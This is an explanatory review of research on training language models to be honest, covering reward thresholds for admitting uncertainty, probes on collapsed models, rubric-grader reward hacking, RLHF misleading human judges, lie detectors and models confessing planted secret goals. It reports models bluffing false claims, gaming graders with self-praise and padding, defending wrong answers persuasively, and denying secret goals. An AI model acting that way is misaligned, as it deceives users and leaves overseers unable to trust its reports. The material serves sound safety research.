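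Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which the researchers define as honesty of 20% or less. Honesty is the share of buggy functions the model calls buggy, or of underivable puzzles it calls underivable. The researchers left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They calculate that including it would lower the critical r from about 1.3b to b on one set of puzzles, but they didn't test this by training a model with it.

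### The pull from correct programs

Half of the functions in training are correct. On those, CORRECT is the right answer, no counterexample can succeed, and every update pushes the model towards CORRECT. Because the model uses the same weights for all functions, some of this push reaches the buggy ones. Honesty rises on a given training step only if

```
p·r/b > 1 + κ        κ = s · (W_correct / W_buggy)
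```

Each W adds up h·(1 − h) over the functions of that kind, where h is the probability that the model says BUGGY. A function adds 0.25 when the model is undecided and nothing when the model always gives the same verdict. The term p is an average that gives more weight to buggy functions on which the model is undecided. The factor s measures how strongly an update on correct functions moves the verdict on buggy ones, relative to an update on buggy functions. The researchers measured s from the model's gradients.

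For the Qwen coder, s was 0.89 and the ratio of the two sums was 1.04, so κ started at about 0.92. The weighted p was 0.67. With b = 1, r would have to exceed about 2.9 for honesty to rise from the first step. As training goes on, the model learns to answer CORRECT consistently for the correct functions, κ shrinks, and the required r falls towards the baseline.

This explains an early dip in runs just above the baseline. At pr/b = 1.25, the share of buggy functions that the coder called buggy fell from 66% to 26% after ten steps and to 0% after thirty, then rose to 39% by step 100. A developer who stopped at step 30 would have concluded that the reward had failed. When the researchers removed the correct functions from training, the dip disappeared, but after thirty steps the model called every correct function buggy too.

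Too large a reward for counterexamples has a similar effect, because it also makes the model more likely to label correct functions BUGGY. The researchers estimate from the measured gradients that this happens above about pr/b = 2.2. The table shows both code models at the end of training. The second, Phi-3.5-mini, has 3.8 billion parameters.

| pr/b | Qwen, buggy called buggy | Qwen, correct called correct | Phi, buggy called buggy | Phi, correct called correct |
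|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At pr/b = 3, the models look very honest by the paper's measure, but they call about half of the correct functions buggy. Recall on buggy functions alone misses this, since a model that always said BUGGY would score 100%. The average of the two columns is more informative, and for Qwen it is 73% before training, 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. Even the best setting improved the model's judgment only slightly, so for these models the main benefit of a well-chosen reward was to avoid making their judgment worse.

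The code experiments locate the threshold only roughly, because each result comes from a single run and no run at a value between 0.95 and 2 settled clearly on one side. The paper's models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and no single run lasted more than 200 steps.

### Paying at random

The rule puzzles allowed a more precise test. A claim that the goal was derivable earned a reward of b even without a valid proof, while a verdict of "underivable" earned r only with a complete and correct list of what does follow. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery. Any "underivable" verdict on an underivable puzzle then had a 0.77 chance of earning r, which matched the model's initial success rate. The checker and the lottery therefore gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker gave more if the lists improved.

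They set pr/b to 0.95, slightly below the threshold, and ran each version four times. All eight runs became less honest at first. In the four runs with the checker, honesty fell to lows of between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps. The four lottery runs ended at 0% or 1%.

The researchers describe this as a race. Below the threshold, bluffs replace attempts, but the checker rewards the attempts that succeed, so the success rate rises as long as the model keeps making attempts. In the recovering runs it reached 0.86 or 0.87, which raised pr/b to about 1.06. By the end, the models' lists were valid 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's. Better lists on comparable puzzles accounted for about 11 of those points, so the gain didn't come just from choosing easier puzzles.

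The checker prevents collapse only in runs that start close to the threshold. At pr/b = 0.80, every run with the checker collapsed, and at 0.93 one of two survived. Before running three seeds with the checker at 0.92 on puzzles with longer proofs, the researchers recorded a prediction that each had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. None recovered in that time, but they ended at 20% to 47% honesty, while the corresponding lottery runs ended at nearly zero.

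### Generous rewards first

If a higher success rate lowers the reward needed for honesty, a developer can start with a large r and reduce it later, which Bottman and Oblomkov call "generous, then cut". The developer trains with the checker at pr/b above 1 until the success rate has risen, and cuts r only if pr/b would still exceed 1 at the new success rate.

One model trained on the easier puzzles for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then for another 100 at a ratio of 0.95, calculated from the original success rate. During the second 100 steps, the model stayed 89% to 99% honest, without the deep dip in honesty seen in the runs that started at 0.95.

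On the puzzles with longer proofs, the first phase rewarded only valid certificates, not unproved claims. This raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. After the reward was lowered, three runs ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for three runs that used the lower reward throughout. The first three runs also had 200 extra training steps, so the difference could come from the order of the rewards, the extra training, or both.

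The first phase also suggests a simpler policy when both verdicts have certificates, as they do in these puzzles: a developer can reward only certificates. Models trained that way stayed at least 90% honest throughout. The schedule is useful when one verdict has no certificate and the developer still has to give it some reward.

### What a collapsed model still represents

Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe to tell the puzzles apart after a collapse. This classifier multiplies a model's internal activations by fixed weights, adds the products and compares the total with a cutoff. The researchers fitted the probe on the easier puzzles before reinforcement learning, when it classified 99% of test puzzles correctly, and left it unchanged afterwards.

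They then applied the probe to ten collapsed models. A positive score means the probe classifies a puzzle as derivable. Derivable puzzles scored between +22 and +27 on average, and underivable ones between +2 and +13. In models that had stayed honest, underivable puzzles averaged between −9 and −18. Training had raised the average scores of underivable puzzles above zero, but given one puzzle of each kind, the probe still scored the derivable one higher 92% to 99% of the time.

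The information needed for an honest answer was therefore still present, as it was in Che's model, which refused questions it could answer when forced. A probe can't show that a model uses that information when it chooses a verdict, so this is weaker than evidence of deliberate deception. With its original cutoff, the probe also labelled 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles derivable, as the model had falsely claimed. A developer using it as a lie detector would have missed most of the false claims, and moving the cutoff would have required new puzzles with known answers.

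## Evidence from subjects without a cheap checker

Researchers can recalibrate a probe for rule puzzles by generating more puzzles with known answers, but they can't do the same for questions about why companies fail. Most subjects lie between these two, and they differ in what a check can establish, how much it costs and how long it takes. The costs and delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Subject | What a check can establish | Cost | Delay |
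|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A proof establishes its formal statement | Little computation, once someone has written both | Seconds to hours |
| Code with a specification | A program meets the specification on every input | The same, with a new proof for each program | Seconds to hours |
| Code with tests | A program fails on some input (passing doesn't prove it correct) | Very little | Seconds |
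| Sourced facts | A claim agrees with certain documents | A search, and a judgment by a model or person | Seconds for a model, minutes for a person |
| Experimental science | A prediction matches a measurement | Equipment, materials and staff | Days to years |
| Medical and legal advice | Experts agree with it, or the case turned out well | Expert time | Hours for a review, months or years for an outcome |
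| Forecasts | The event happened or didn't | Almost nothing | Until the date of the event |
| Ethics | The facts are right and the argument is consistent, but not that its values are right | Readers' time | No later event settles it |
| A model's reports about itself | The report matches the model's behaviour, or a state that researchers planted | Experiments with access to the model | Hours to days |

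Checking a forecast requires waiting for the outcome, and one outcome is weak evidence of whether the stated probability was sound. A 30% forecast of rain may have been sound even if it rained, so testing it takes many similar forecasts. A developer can avoid the wait by training on past events, but then has to make sure the model hasn't already read about the outcomes.

### Why checks fail

Some tasks have no agreed specification. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that creative writing and open-ended questions can have several good answers, whose quality depends on context, preferences or long-term consequences. Other tasks have a clear goal, but the outcome is slow to appear and ambiguous. For example, a patient who recovers after following a chatbot's advice might have recovered without it.

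Experts can judge advice sooner, but they are few, and reinforcement learning can require millions of judgments. Yang and colleagues add that human evaluation gets more expensive as traces get longer. On tasks at the limit of their ability, experts may also need a model's help to find errors, so they depend partly on the kind of system they are checking.

Nobody can look up whether a model believes its own answer, because that depends on the model's internal state. Testing a lie detector requires models that say the opposite of what they believe. Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that the models researchers have trained to test detectors often don't do so, which makes both good and bad results from earlier detectors hard to interpret.

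A program can often check some of the work behind a conclusion even when there is no easy way to check the conclusion itself. *K-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on real scientific requests and tagged answers that claimed too much. The rate ranged from 6.4% to 68.2% across models and didn't follow overall ability. Two models with nearly the same overall score had rates of 9.7% and 32.6%. A program can easily record whether an agent used its evidence and verified its results, so a developer could reward agents for doing both. However, an agent could earn that reward without understanding the evidence it looked at.

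### Grading with rubrics

The usual substitute for a checker is a language model that grades answers with a rubric. Suppose the rubric for a question about a drug gives 5 points for naming the common side effects, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for a warning about alcohol. An answer that meets only the first two criteria earns 8 of the 10 points, so its reward is 0.8, which GRPO uses as it would a reward from a checker.

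*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) tested how well this works in medicine and science. Researchers at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers, but its grades weren't used in training. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong grader agreed on 92% of both.

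With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected. With the weak grader, this share grew during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The better grader therefore prevented the problem from growing but still credited many criteria that the answers didn't meet.

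The two graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, read into an answer a claim it never made, or accepted something on the right topic in place of the specific point. Hurried human examiners often make these mistakes too.

On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, a decline that the training reward didn't show. The researchers found a warning sign that needs no outside judges. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. This measure closely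 followed the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. It depends on how the model interprets the rubric, so it probably wouldn't reveal a misinterpretation that the model shares with the grader.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect grader can apply only the criteria it is given. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three judges compare answers from the original model and the medical model trained with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

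The rubrics' weighting may explain this result. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. It's easy to list what a good answer should mention, but there are too many ways to be wrong or misleading to list them all. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. The answers grew longer and contained more incorrect claims. The factual reward based on the share of supported claims also led to padding, even though it checked the claims.

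These findings depend on judgments made by models. On single criteria, the models agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as such experts agree with each other. Their overall preferences were not tested against experts', and their preference for the original model could partly reflect a bias against long answers. Each setup had only one training run.

### Flattering the grader

Models can also influence a grader directly. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early on, the model began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the grader gave it credit for them. The researchers trained a better grader on experts' verdicts and added two criteria to every rubric: the answer must be free of odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and it must be complete.

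The team reports that this solved the problem, though it gives examples rather than counts as evidence. The finished model met every criterion on 58.1% of the test prompts, up from 51.4%. But the added criteria cover tricks the researchers had already noticed.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, June 2026) planted flaws in a grader so that they would know exactly what the model could exploit. They trained Qwen3-4B with an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature, which was either certain words, blessings, self-praise or a particular layout. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs.

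The model began exploiting some flaws much sooner than others. On one set of instructions, it began exploiting the favoured words after about 116 steps, the layout after 301 and self-praise after 478. The researchers explain the order by how often each feature already appeared in good answers. If good answers tend to contain a favoured word, the model uses that word more as its answers improve, and the bonus then increases its use further.

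Self-praise came late but did the most damage. The table gives scores for the models trained on medical questions.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Rubric without a planted flaw | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for blessings | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

A general test could have missed this kind of damage. After training on the instruction set with the self-praise bonus, the model's score on a strict test of instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, its score rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge model rewards some of the same tricks.

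### Changing the criteria at every step

A model can most easily exploit a criterion that always counts toward its score. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) proposed leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. The method scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

They first reproduced the problem with Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs over 20 times as much, graded some of them as a check. On HealthBench's hardest questions, the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72%. In science, the score from Sonnet fell by about 22 points from its peak.

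Leaving out half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The largest gains at any model size were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Repeated criteria weaken the method, because if three criteria cover the same thing, dropping a random half of the list removes all three only about one time in eight. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

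However, the method only slowed the decline. With half the criteria missing, the science score still fell 16 points from its peak. The ordinary run peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it there would have given a developer a better model than the new method produced by the end. The developer would need the expensive judge to know when to stop, but only for occasional checks.

### Training against human judgment

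Human judges have weaknesses too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. People then had three minutes, with access to the story, to decide which answer was right.

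Training raised people's approval of the model's answers by 6 to 9 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was right. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for this task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one based on general chatbot preferences. The trained models selected or invented evidence to defend wrong answers. In a programming version, the false-positive rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. The training reward in that version came from a program's two simplest tests instead of human feedback, because people checking code tend to write simple tests.

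Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the experiment had serious flaws. The reward models were never given the stories, so they had no way to determine which answer was right. The model in training was given only the beginning of each story, and GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. This setup can reward a model for sounding convincing but not for being right.

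Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, giving both models the full stories and using a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and the original effect disappeared. They repeated only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. Wen's team told them that the reward models' limited information was part of the design.

So the 2024 figures are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the reward model usually sees the relevant text. They are more informative about subjects where the grader can't look up the facts, such as a historical dispute that depends on unpublished letters. A reward based on such grading isn't directly tied to the truth and can measure little besides how persuasive the writing is.

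### Penalizing the errors that people miss

*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions about images, tested people's ability to find errors more directly. Volunteers had 20 seconds to say whether an image matched a claim about it. Five people judged each item, and an error usually counted as elusive if at most two of them judged it correctly. For example, calling a cloudy sky clear is an obvious error, but calling a boat wooden is an elusive one because the material is hard to make out.

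The researchers set the penalty for a wrong answer according to the share of people who judged the claim correctly. A claim that only 20% of people judged correctly has a weight of 0.8, and one that everyone judged correctly has a weight of 0. With a penalty strength of 1, a wrong answer earns −0.8 on the first claim and 0 on the second. In a group where half the answers are right, the advantages are then ±0.9 for the first claim and ±0.5 for the second. As with the abstention penalties, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel this difference, so the researchers left that step out.

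The table shows accuracy on questions with elusive errors.

| Model | Before training | Accuracy reward | Accuracy reward with weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.9% | 44.5% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.9% | 58.9% | 64.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 32.7% | 56.8% | 65.1% |

The penalty added 5.8 to 9.7 points on these questions, and overall accuracy also rose slightly. Ten people then looked for errors in image descriptions by the three versions of the LLaVA model, without knowing which version had written each one. They detected 70.0% of the original model's errors, 60.0% of those made by the version trained for accuracy alone, and 77.2% of those made by the version trained with the penalty.

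The drop from 70% to 60% could have happened without the model learning to mislead. Accuracy training removed about 58% of LLaVA's mistakes on questions with obvious errors but only 36% on those with elusive ones, so the remaining mistakes were harder to find on average. Either way, a more accurate model can leave users less able to catch its errors. The remedy also needs people's results on many of the training questions and a correct answer to every one, so it can't help where the answer is in dispute.

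### Whether honesty carries over

Training on checkable questions would be much more valuable if it also made models more honest on other questions, but there is little evidence that it does. None of the studies below trained a model on machine-checked derivations and then measured its honesty on questions that nobody can check. Such a test is hard to score, so researchers use substitutes, such as factual questions from outside the training subject or secrets they planted themselves.

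*The MASK Benchmark* found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that gains in ability transfer unevenly between kinds of task. Training on chat prompts with a learned reward model improved maths and code nearly as much as RLVR on maths did, but training with a verifier improved open-ended answers only up to a point, whatever the prompts. That study measured the quality of answers, not their honesty.

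Calibration has some of the best evidence of transfer. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers and had them state their confidence before and after reasoning. Confidence before reasoning should match the model's success rate over several attempts at the problem, and confidence after reasoning should reflect whether this particular answer is right. The table gives the calibration error of the 7-billion-parameter model.

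| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Answer reward only | Confidence after reasoning | Confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| GPQA, hard science questions | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| TriviaQA | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| SimpleQA | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Rewarding only right answers to maths problems made the model more overconfident about science and trivia. Rewarding accurate confidence in maths made it better calibrated on all the other tests. A 30-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

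But better calibration didn't always help the model pick out its wrong answers. On GPQA, the smaller model's ranking score was 0.58 before training and 0.59 after. That model had mostly learned to be less confident about hard science in general. The larger model's score rose from 0.63 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, where only 5% of answers were right, the smaller model's average stated confidence was still around 35%.

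All of these tests have answer keys. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) also tested its "universal" training only on factual questions. A model that learns to say "60% sure" about chemistry may or may not do the same about a moral argument, where it isn't clear what being right 60% of the time would mean.

General training in honesty can also make models more truthful for reasons other than learning honesty. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) took Chinese models that withhold politically sensitive facts and trained them on examples of honest conversation. The models became more truthful about those facts. But training on ordinary chat examples from the Alpaca dataset, as a control, also worked well, and most of that benefit disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote the Alpaca answers. Some of the gain may therefore have come from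 copying models with different political habits, rather than from learning honesty.

### Confessing to planted secrets

One positive result concerns models' reports about themselves. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half of them, the model answers a school-level question falsely. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model always replies honestly.

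The researchers next gave the model long tasks with a goal that they told it to keep secret. In one task it had to book visitors' flights only on American Airlines, even though this cost far more. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a secret goal. The trained model admitted it almost every time, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of the runs that had no secret goal. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task.

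This is transfer, since the training examples contained no secret goals. But the goal was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to report text it had read. A goal that a model had acquired in training, without reading a description of it, could be much harder to report. Starting with an open question such as "What is your secret objective?" also led to more denials than starting with a multiple-choice question. The model still pursued its secret goals as successfully as before.

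However, in a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that the trained model makes more factual mistakes on questions similar to those in its training, which included deliberately false answers.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) is closer to the harder case. It trained models to describe behaviours they had learned in earlier training, and the skill extended to new kinds of behaviour more widely than in previous work. The study didn't test whether the models were examining their own internal states or inferring the answer in some other way.

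That difference matters because an accurate report can have the wrong source. Suppose a neuron is usually active when the text is in French. A model could learn to report the neuron's activity by noticing the French, and its reports would be accurate on ordinary text without depending on the neuron. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained hundreds of models to report three kinds of simple internal signals and found that ordinary supervised training leads to such shortcuts. To reduce these shortcuts, they changed a signal artificially and trained the model to report the new value. Swapping one rule in a puzzle works similarly, because it can change whether a conclusion is derivable without changing the usual signs that it is.

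Other studies support a cautious view. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) planted concepts in models' internal activations and found that the models could report them correctly only some of the time. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), faithful reports appeared long after a model had learned the task, then improved suddenly and transferred to some extent between tasks. A developer who stopped training when task accuracy levelled off could miss this stage. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on models' special access to their own states mixed. One model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

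### Detecting lies and training without answers

If models don't reliably report their own dishonesty, a separate detector might find it. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open models. On new kinds of cases, the trained detectors barely did better than the same models given only instructions, and larger models prompted the same way often beat them. A reward based on such a detector would be least reliable on unfamiliar questions, where developers most need it.

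Another approach is to train without reference answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps predict what other models say. The researchers trained a model to be deceptive and then retrained it with this reward, using four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy.

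The questions did have correct answers, which the researchers used to measure the result, so honest models could agree on the facts. On a moral question, models trained on similar text might agree because they share a bias, and peer prediction could reward that agreement too.
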